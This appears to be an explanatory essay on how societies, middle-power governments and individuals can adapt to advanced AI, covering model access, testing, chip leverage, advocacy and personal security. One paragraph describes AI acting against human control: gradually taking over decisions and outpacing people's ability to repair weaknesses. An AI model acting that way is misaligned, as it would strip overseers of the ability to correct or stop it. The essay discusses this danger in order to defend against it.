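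The trial found no significant difference, but with only about 75 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested novices, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

The trial can no longer show what AI does for a novice today, because by December 2026 anyone could download a model with greater general ability than those the participants used. Newer models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment or guiding someone through a difficult step, and only a new trial could measure that. But a new trial would also be out of date by the time it was published. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, more than half a year after the models they tested had appeared, and more capable models had been released by then. If a trial takes as long as the adaptation buffer, researchers learn of a danger only when the buffer is nearly over,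 so they also need faster tests, even if those are less realistic.

### Where adaptation could fail

Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. If AI advances so fast that societies face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, together with economic disruption and international conflict, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

The hospital example shows why the speed of preparation matters. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears every six months and becomes widely available six months later. The hospital needs 18 months to prepare for each and can work on only one at a time. It is 12 months late for the first, 24 for the second and 36 for the third. A longer buffer before each ability spreads would reduce every delay, but the hospital would keep falling further behind until it could prepare as fast as new dangers arrived. Defences that work against many attacks,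 such as reliable backups, are therefore more valuable than a separate response to each new ability.

Some dangers may come with no buffer. Toner points out that someone might invent a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. The weights would already be on thousands of machines, and defenders would have no warning before the technique appeared. Defenders may have more capable closed models, but Toner expects this advantage to help only to some extent and in some cases. A better model can write a fix in minutes, but a hospital, for example, would still have to install it.

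Adaptation is even less certain to work against AI that acts against human control. Toner leaves this danger out because societies have no experience with machines more capable than people, but Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual form of it, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. They suggest limiting automation where the stakes are high, requiring people to approve important decisions, and removing AI systems that make harmful ones. These measures could work while people still have the power to enforce them. Some ordinary defences would also help, since a well-secured server keeps out both criminals and runaway AI agents. But an AI system more capable than people could find weaknesses faster than they could repair them, and they might not get a second chance after a failure.

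## What states without a leading AI company can do

Governments can strengthen hospitals and power grids at home, but American and Chinese companies and officials largely decide how fast AI advances and who may use the best models. This is uncomfortable for "middle powers", countries such as Britain, Germany, Japan and India that have economic or diplomatic influence but no leading AI company. Poorer countries are worse off because they have less to bargain with.

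### The June restrictions seen from abroad

In early June 2026, Anthropic extended Mythos access to organisations in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government barred foreigners from Mythos and Fable. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment conclude in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that much of the world depends on "the whims of the U.S. government" for frontier AI.

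*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Few of their contracts offered any remedy. Continuity plans usually cover a supplier that fails, and Anthropic had not failed. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

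Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, but the government lifted the restrictions within three weeks. A government that builds a foreign model into its tax office or cyber defences still has to plan for the possibility that officials in another country could withdraw it within days, without published criteria. China could also stop its companies from publishing new models.

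The damage from a cut-off would depend on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium". A country that loses access can download a substitute if the gap is small, but it may have nothing comparable to use if AI is advancing fast and the gap is large.

### Negotiating access

A government that wants guaranteed access needs something to offer, such as a large market, cheap electricity or sites for data centres. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after talks, and that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The United Arab Emirates made a more formal bargain, in which it secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation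 with China.

In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment suggests a similar exchange, in which allies host computing power for American companies and receive access to models in return. Forethought, a research group, argues that such countries should use America's need for their help against China as leverage.

A company cannot keep its promise if its government forbids it to. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want agreements between governments, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Even such agreements might not be fully credible. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because the United States could deny others GPS in a crisis. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also expect that a severe chip shortage could force the US government to choose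 between its own security agencies and allied customers.

Dependence can also expose a state to political pressure. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* says that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies.

### Testing models at home

Expertise can give a middle power its own evidence about powerful AI. Britain's AI Security Institute received Mythos in April and published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated attacks, while most governments could only read about the system. A testing institute needs specialists, secure computers and developers willing to share models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that evaluation and training skilled staff cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

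Other countries can share the benefit without building an institute of the same size. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI bodies on security, testing and evaluation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Three days earlier, France's Élysée had published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

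Testing a model does not give a government control of it or a right to use it. Even the British institute depends on developers that could stop cooperating. Its findings are most useful where ministers can act on them, for example by warning hospitals or refusing to buy a model for public services.

### Rules for a large market

A country without a frontier developer can set conditions for selling AI models there, though it cannot control how companies create them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes this influence over deployment in its definition of an AI middle power. If the country's market is large enough, companies may follow its rules everywhere to avoid making separate versions of a product. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's success in spreading its standards.

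Some rules have more effect abroad than others. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so a risk assessment written for European officials also describes the model that Kenyans and Canadians use. But a company can obey a European rule that delays a release by delaying it only in Europe.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, while Meta refused. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models that year excluded companies based in the EU. Europe could therefore end up with stricter rules and fewer products. Its rules would also do little about a dangerous model that an American company used only internally.

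A developer would find it harder to abandon a larger group of countries. Suppose it earns $50 billion a year, with 15 per cent coming from the EU and 35 per cent from a group made up of the EU and several other middle powers. If the EU alone imposed a safety requirement that cost the developer $10 billion, complying would cost more than the $7.5 billion it earns there. If the whole group imposed the same requirement, the developer would do better to comply, because it earns $17.5 billion from those countries. These figures are invented and leave out what the countries would lose if the developer left anyway.

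Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose this kind of joint condition. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to join EU members in requiring pre-release tests and independent audits. The plan needs members to keep to the conditions, but any of them could attract investment by quietly dropping them.

### Leverage over the chip supply

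The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in a stronger position because American developers depend on their chipmaking machines, memory and factories. Winter-Levy and colleagues think this kind of leverage is useful in almost every future they consider, and most useful in the futures most dangerous to middle powers.

Cutting off chip supplies would work slowly, however. Washington can cut off a model in days, but chips already in American data centres would keep working if deliveries stopped. AI chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a year without new chips would leave American companies with 40 per cent of the computing power they would otherwise have had. At a halving time of three and a half months, the formula for chip shortages gives a delay of about four and a half months (3.5 × log₂ 2.5). A ban on new Dutch machines alone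 would take even longer to have an effect, because existing factories could keep making chips.

The threat of an embargo could work because the financial damage would be much greater than the technical delay. But an embargo would also hurt the country imposing it. Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Netherlands would be damaging its largest technology company. When Congress considered further controls on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in autumn 2026, European leaders asked for restraint. These countries probably gain more from reminding Washington that the dependence is mutual than from threatening an embargo.

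Most middle powers have no leading AI company and cannot create one quickly. Some have other advantages. A Chatham House paper from February 2026 cites cheap and reliable energy, which data centres need in enormous quantities.

### Running open models on domestic computers

No one abroad can switch off an open-weight model stored on a country's own machines. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open models are already good enough for most business work and cost far less than closed American ones. It advises governments to plan from the start how they would leave a supplier.

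This option is affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip. At that price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3 would cost $2–3 million, and 20 such systems would cost roughly $40–60 million. Staff, electricity and backup sites would cost extra.

Britain's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, mainly because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. A group of British companies is using it to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

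A state with its own computers still depends partly on other countries. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in an index from CNAS, a Washington think tank, involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The chips are mostly American designs, and a country that downloads today's open model needs somebody to publish the next one. In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, which could also affect allies.

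Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping copies of the weights in the country and regularly practising the switch from a closed model to an open one. An open model several months behind can sort security alerts and review code, but it may be inadequate against an attacker with a better model.

### A joint project

If access deals fail, middle powers could build a frontier model together. Reed's summary describes an allied project costing about $500 billion as the only true hedge. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes starting with small groups, such as India, France and Japan. It cites Airbus, which European countries created because none could compete alone with American aircraft makers.

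The EU's InvestAI programme is the nearest existing attempt. It aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. One American site, xAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in America, and Europe would still import the chips.

Even $500 billion is less than the roughly $650 billion that large American technology companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone, according to Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*. A joint project would need steady funding through many elections and agreement on who hosts the computers, who may use the model and who decides whether to release it. Airbus had years to catch up with aircraft that changed slowly, whereas an AI project would be chasing competitors whose models improve every few months.

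Success would also add a competitor to the race that many of these governments want to slow. A bloc that pooled its buying power, testing and security work would avoid this problem and spend far less. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman is sceptical of middle-power cooperation more broadly, because he considers these countries already dangerously dependent. This is a good reason to begin with cooperation that does not require them to break with either superpower.

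### How one state might spend $2 billion

Suppose a mid-sized country has $2 billion to spend on AI over four years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1–3 billion for training one frontier model in late 2027. The country could perhaps afford to train one on rented computing power, but it would have little or nothing left over. If open-weight models continued to trail closed ones by a few months, anyone could soon download an equivalent model for free.

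Staying at the frontier would be much harder than reaching it once. Training costs have risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the first model cost $2 billion and the country trained one a year, four models would cost about $46 billion at the slower rate and $119 billion at the faster one. Growth may slow as electricity and money run short, but even at a constant price, four models would cost $8 billion, four times the budget.

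The same $2 billion could instead pay for all of the following:

| Purpose | Cost over four years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers running open or licensed models | $300 million | Woodward and Rogoyski: tens to low hundreds of millions |
| Testing and skilled staff | $240 million | Woodward and Rogoyski: tens of millions a year |
| Ten models adapted to national languages and needs | $60 million | Woodward and Rogoyski: single-digit millions each |
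| Access to two foreign closed models | $200 million | Illustrative |
| Defence of 1,000 hospitals, utilities and local authorities | $1 billion | Illustrative: $250,000 a year each |
| Emergency reserve | $200 million | Illustrative |

Half the money goes to defence because most AI-assisted attacks still exploit old weaknesses. $250,000 a year could pay a specialist company to maintain a hospital's systems. The hospital would keep that protection even if the country lost access to American models.

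This portfolio would not make the country equal to the United States, and the country could still lose its access. But if it bought one frontier model instead, it would face the same problem within a year or so, and its hospitals would be undefended. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. *Import Imperatives* (Leicht) warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that AI will always be available to buy. The case for a national frontier model is stronger for a state as rich as the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, though it too relies on American chips.

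### Pressing for limits on superintelligence

None of these purchases would protect a country if an American or Chinese company lost control of a superintelligence. Middle powers therefore have an interest in how those companies develop AI, even if they never use the products.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. Norway and Finland led the effort. The signatories want mandatory tests before deployment, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses certain levels of ability. By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call.

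The statement is not binding and does not specify those levels. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers also decided not to request a slowdown or pause. This probably made the text easier to sign, but it meant the leaders asked for less than some AI companies were already proposing.

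Britain's prime minister has since promised to lead work on a global agreement, and AI will be prominent in Britain's G20 presidency next year, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027.

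Persuasion reports that over 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on AI, up to a ban on superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has made a more dramatic proposal, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He suggests that a middle power declare a national emergency over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever better AI, and describe this work as a threat to its citizens' lives. The declaration would be meant to make the issue respectable, so that other governments felt able to act.

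A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how this could work. Suppose ten governments are privately worried, but each will speak only after others have. The first needs to see one other government speak, the second needs two, and so on up to ten. Left alone, they all stay silent. If an eleventh government declares an emergency, the first follows, then the second, and eventually all ten. But if the second government needs four examples instead of two, only the first follows. The same declaration could therefore start a worldwide movement or achieve almost nothing, and nobody can tell beforehand which.

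Climate policy is a partial precedent. Declarations of a climate emergency spread quickly, but they did not require the largest emitters to change their policies. Britain's House of Commons declared an emergency in May 2019, and the Irish and Canadian parliaments followed within two months. Britain also passed a law to reach net zero emissions by 2050, although advisers had already been preparing that target. World emissions fell during the pandemic and then rose again.

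An AI declaration would face the same difficulty. It would have little legal force over companies in California or Beijing, so its success would depend on influencing the American and Chinese governments. But far fewer organisations would need to change course than in climate policy. The declaration would be more credible if the government sacrificed something for it, for example if the Netherlands tied it to exports of chipmaking machines, or if a country refused to host data centres used for self-improving AI. Such measures would invite retaliation, though several governments acting together would be less exposed to it. A declaration that responded to a specific incident would be harder to dismiss as symbolic.

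### Countries with less to bargain with

Poorer states face many of the same dangers but have fewer of these options. A ransomware attack in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, and AI makes such attacks cheaper. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that countries in Latin America and elsewhere could end up supplying data, serving as testing grounds and buying surveillance technology under other countries' AI strategies.

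Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners, though the hardware and platforms will also be foreign. A contract for such a site could reserve some computing power for Kenyan universities and public services, which would be more useful than rent alone. Countries with similar languages could also share the cost of adapting open models, at a few million dollars each.

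A small government may get its cheapest protection without owning AI. It could move its websites to a host that installs updates automatically, since hosting companies repaired websites far faster than most server owners did during the PHP emergency. It could also keep offline copies of essential records, such as those for land and taxes.

Representation is harder to get. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November without the other countries that any agreement between them would affect. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, but no Latin American leader was among the original 22 signatories. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a new UN institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sees the G7 and G20 as more focused forums. Most poorer states belong to neither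 group, so they have reason to prefer the UN, where they have votes.

These states may also have bargaining power in treaty negotiations. A long halt would need nearly every country to join, so poorer states could ask for access to approved models, test results and help with security in return for signing, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members peaceful nuclear technology.

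## What a person without much influence can do

Most people have even less to bargain with than a small state. *How can average people contribute to AI safety* quotes a passage in which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, imagines a society where most people are "acutely aware of AI but powerless". Only the staff of AI companies and some people in government and the military can change AI's course there.

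An ordinary person can still try to influence what governments and companies do, and can prepare for some of the damage. The two should be judged differently, because a letter to a legislator has a tiny chance of affecting everyone, while backing up family photographs has a good chance of helping one family. Neither can replace the other, since stored water would not help against a superintelligence and a new law would not recover a stolen email account.

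### How much public opinion matters

On 25 November 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, published a list of seven projects for people who cannot work on AI full time. He argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that few of them treat it as a top priority. If they did, and politicians knew it, governments would fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. Most of his suggestions are therefore meant to make people care more about the issue.

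American polls support the first part of this. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which 67 per cent of respondents think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. But HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the Democrats' large gains in November.

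One well-known argument is that none of this matters much. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government decisions on almost 1,800 American policy questions. Once they allowed for the preferences of rich people and organised interests, average citizens seemed to have almost no independent influence. Critics replied that average and rich Americans want the same thing on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. Many of the questions also got little public attention, and lobbyists are most successful on issues that few voters follow.

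The midterm campaign suggests that public attention can change how the AI industry spends its political money. The two largest political funds backed by the industry spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. According to an analysis by The Intercept, as reported by HR NEWS, they cut back once it was clear how voters felt about AI and data centres. The money still helped to defeat one of the industry's targets.

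### Contacting a representative

Wiblin recommends writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives. He claims that over 90 per cent of US congressional staff say a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. The figure most likely comes from surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. The foundation's percentages combine staff who expect "some" influence with those who expect "a lot", so they include people who think a visit would matter only a little. Staff also have reason to be polite about the value of hearing from voters, and may not know what changed a member's mind.

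Experiments avoid this problem by measuring votes. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Bergan had earlier found that emails to New Hampshire legislators about a workplace smoking ban had a substantial effect.

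These results are encouraging, but Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the 12-point estimate is imprecise. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators, and have usually heard from party leaders and donors. *The Limits of Lobbying*, which describes four experiments in two other state legislatures, found no detectable effect when interest groups did the lobbying. Personal contact from voters probably works better than lobbying by interest groups, but less well on Congress than it did in Michigan.

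80,000 Hours sensibly advises people writing to a politician to give their address in the district, explain their worry in their own words, make one specific request and ask for a reply. Form letters count for much less. As AI-written messages fill politicians' inboxes, a call or a visit is more likely to stand out. Wiblin also suggests writing again every six months or so about whatever has changed.

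Americans have several bills to choose from. Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, lists five efforts in Congress, including these:

- The FRONTIER Act would make leading developers publish safety reports and let the government halt the release of higher-risk models, but would override some state laws.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their most advanced systems down, and let officials order them to.
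- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal department had set safeguards.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so a constituent who writes in December should ask whether their member will support reintroducing a bill. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin therefore expects more from measures with support in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft, than from a strong standalone law. Even a member who would never vote for a ban might vote for one of these measures.

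In Britain, three people at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. They did it largely by asking for meetings and talking openly about human extinction. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, wrote in 2025 that few of the legislators knew much about the subject, so an informed constituent is more useful than one might expect. But ControlAI had no comparison group, the politicians who agreed to meet may have been unusually open to persuasion, and signing a statement is easy. The signatures have not yet led to a British law that limits frontier AI.

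### What one afternoon is worth

If 1,000 personal contacts raise a bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, each contact adds 0.002 points on average, or one chance in 50,000. The Michigan result gives a similar figure under invented but reasonable assumptions. If 40 calls make one member 12 points more likely to support a bill, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that this member's vote decides the outcome, the calls together add 0.12 points to the bill's chance of passing, or 0.003 points each.

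One chance in 50,000 can be worth a lot or very little, depending on what the bill would achieve:

| What the bill would do if it passed | Average benefit of one contact |
|---|---|
| Save society $1 million | $20 |
| Save society $1 billion | $20,000 |
| Cut the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 lives |
| Cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 | 16 lives, counting only people alive today |

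For someone who values an afternoon at $100, spending it this way is worthwhile if the bill would be worth more than $5 million to society. Most national laws that work at all would be worth that much. If the real effect is a hundred times smaller, the bill has to be worth $500 million, which a good law on hospital security or dangerous biology might still be. A persuasive letter could also do harm if it supports a badly written law, which could delay useful medicine or shield a company from stricter state rules.

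The effect of a contact can differ greatly from the average. The tenth letter to an undecided representative matters far more than the ten-thousandth to one who decided years ago, so it is worth finding out what a representative has already said about AI before writing.

The last row of the table shows why people who fear extinction find almost any effort worthwhile. It is also a reason to distrust the calculation at that scale. With billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance of helping seems to justify spending an afternoon, so nearly every action would look worthwhile and the calculation could not help anyone choose. For large stakes, it is better to compare actions with each other, such as a visit to an undecided member with a visit to a decided one, or an hour of writing letters with an hour of posting online.

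### Conversation and which messages move people

Wiblin's first suggestion is to tell friends, relatives and colleagues candidly about one's concerns. Plausibly, people judge which views are reasonable partly by what those they trust say openly, and some experiments support this. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers listened without judging and asked people about their own experiences. But when Broockman and Kalla combined 49 experiments on American election campaigns, they found that campaign contact had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. A friend who listens may be more persuasive than a campaigner who is a stranger, but nobody has measured this for AI.

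Public comment is less likely to help. Wiblin believes that somebody is funding networks of fake accounts to make unlimited AI development look popular, and that these may mislead journalists and officials who spend their days on social media. He wants ordinary people to post their real views and correct popular errors. He admits he does not know who runs the accounts, and his claim that they work is a guess. A single post takes little time, but arguing online for hours leaves less time for calls and visits, which have better evidence behind them.

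There is less agreement about what people should talk about. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Each participant read about one harm from AI, and the researchers then measured participants' willingness to act. Environmental damage was the most effective subject. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition.

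A Seismic Foundation survey of over 10,000 people in five countries supports the same conclusion. About 60 per cent worried that AI would replace human relationships, and 70 per cent wanted people to stay in control of decisions. By Seismic's figures, concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The survey came before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed it, so opinion may have changed. It also measured concern, which is a poor guide to action. Job loss, for example, ranks second among people's worries but came well behind the environment in the trial.

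ControlAI's success with an extinction message is consistent with this. A legislator in a private meeting has a duty to think about national disasters and some power to prevent them, while a member of the public who reads about extinction may see nothing they can do about it. In experiments with about 10,800 British and American participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that talk of extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

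Choosing a message for its effect risks dishonesty, because a claim can move people and still be false. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, fairly objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. *Conflicted on AI politics*, whose writer left a job to work on a problem of this kind, says critics greatly overstate AI's use of energy and water. Someone who agrees should not campaign on water in order to slow down superintelligence. Most people who fear a catastrophe also sincerely care about scams, children's safety or companies escaping blame, and can start with those issues.

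PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and its list *Take action* advises supporters to leave out caveats unless someone asks. That may win attention, but a legislator who later finds an exaggeration will trust the next letter less. A supporter could instead write, "I think there is a serious chance of this, and here is why," which still takes a position and is easy to defend.

### Voting, money and groups

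One vote rarely decides an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, or about 1 in 10 million in a few close states. But voting takes an hour, and the winner controls far more than AI policy. The odds are better in primaries and local elections because fewer people vote, and candidates' views on AI are often still unsettled. Asking a candidate about AI at a public meeting may achieve more than voting, since everyone in the room hears the answer.

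Humans in Control (2026), an American group founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its paid organisers train volunteers, who then recruit and lead teams, mainly in states that vote early in the primaries. Its ultimate goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. The group says that grassroots pressure alone would not produce such an agreement and that it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay. The 2028 election may also come too late if AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect.

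The campaigns for a pause are still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. PauseAI's largest protest at that time, in London in February, had attracted about 300. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) advertised another London march for 21 November.

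Local campaigns against data centres have stopped far more. More than 800 groups in 49 American states oppose particular projects, and local opposition held up over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to end a project. These campaigns have a visible target, members who live beside it and a local board that can reject it. A company can often build elsewhere, so a local victory may do little to slow AI overall, but it still gives people who objected to the noise or electricity bills what they wanted.

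Small donors compete with an industry that can raise more than $100 million for an election. Money also helps people get meetings with senior officials. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, Kalla and Broockman had a campaign group request meetings, and senior officials attended more than three times as often when the request described the visitors as donors. The best reason to give to campaign groups is that they have so little money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that they are badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and need money within weeks. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, and the groups mostly wrote their own descriptions for that roundup, so a donor should ask for independent evidence of a group's achievements. A modest monthly gift lets a group plan, and volunteering for a few weeks is a good way to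 find out whether it is competent.

### The lawsuit against five developers

People can also act together through the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

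California's main law of this kind lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. A private plaintiff has to show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice, so a citizen who only fears a future disaster would probably fail. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed an organisation to meet this test by showing that it had spent its own resources responding to the practice, which may help the nonprofits.

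A judge will probably hesitate to halt an industry that Congress and the state legislature have chosen to regulate much more lightly. The developers can also point to the benefits of their products, and SB 53, California's safety law, allows frontier development to continue. But the case could matter even without a complete victory, because if it survives the early motions, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Individuals can support the groups bringing the case, or give evidence if an AI product has harmed them.

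### Violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he had written about the danger of extinction from AI, and that officers reportedly found a document in his bag listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

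Attacking people over AI is wrong. It risks killing or maiming them, their families and anyone else in the building, and predicting that a company's work may end in disaster gives nobody the right to do that. An attack also would not prevent the disaster, because several companies in two countries build frontier models, their knowledge is spread across thousands of people, and another executive would quickly take over. The usual excuse, that a few lives count for little against everyone's, wrongly assumes that an attack would save everyone else.

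Violence would also make a halt less likely. It gives officials a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a security threat, and it would drive away the legislators and company employees whose support campaigners need. Omar Wasow, who studied American protests of the 1960s, found that peaceful ones moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, the party more sympathetic to civil rights, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. Many people online applauded the attack on Altman's home, but their approval does not give campaigners votes in Congress. Anyone who learns that a person is planning violence should tell the police.

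### Reporting wrongdoing and changing career

A few people without much power work at AI companies, where they can press for change. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and let him keep the shares. Staff can also act together. Shapira mentions an open letter on slowing development signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) mentions new clauses that restrict what AI company staff may say, so staff who speak out still need to be careful.

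Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures, so an employee should talk to an independent lawyer before going public, keep dated notes, and avoid copying confidential files without advice. People outside AI companies can also report problems. A nurse who sees a diagnostic program miss obvious cases, or a council worker who finds that a supplier hid a breach, can tell a manager or regulator and may prevent harm within weeks.

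Changing career is the largest of these commitments. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) urges people who already expect superintelligence within a year or two to switch to AI safety at once, because 2027 could be the last year in which outsiders can affect the result. If those forecasts are wrong, someone who left a job saving children's lives has given up work that was certain to do good, as Rodriguez partly acknowledges. 80,000 Hours exists to encourage such moves and sees them more favourably than most careers advisers would.

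More people are suited to AI safety work than might think they are. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* says that organisations in the field need event planners, writers, managers and people with government experience as well as researchers. It warns that academics early in their careers would probably damage their prospects by moving. For most people, the sensible first step is to apply while still employed, which takes only some evenings, or to volunteer for a month. An offer from a competent organisation is better evidence of fit than enthusiasm.

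### Securing accounts

Preparation at home is easier to justify because most of it also protects against ordinary crime, accidents and bad weather. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, Nolan compares planning for AI's economic effects to planning for a hurricane that may destroy the city or miss it. Secure accounts, backups, a way to verify who is calling, a few days' supplies and some savings are worth having whatever one believes about AI.

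Email is the first account to secure, because a thief who controls it can ask shops, social networks and other services to send password resets there, and so take over those accounts too. Madhavapeddy (2026) adds in *AI 'prepping' for the medium term* that losing access to email can be nearly as bad. Google recently suspended one man's account after a false fraud alert, and Madhavapeddy doubts that the man would have got it back without publicity.

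The basic protections take about an hour:

1. Give the email account a long password that no other account shares, and let a password manager create and remember the rest.
2. Turn on two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A passkey or a physical security key is safer, because a fake website cannot trick its owner into typing it in.
3. Print the recovery codes and keep them at home.
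4. Let phones, computers and routers install updates automatically.

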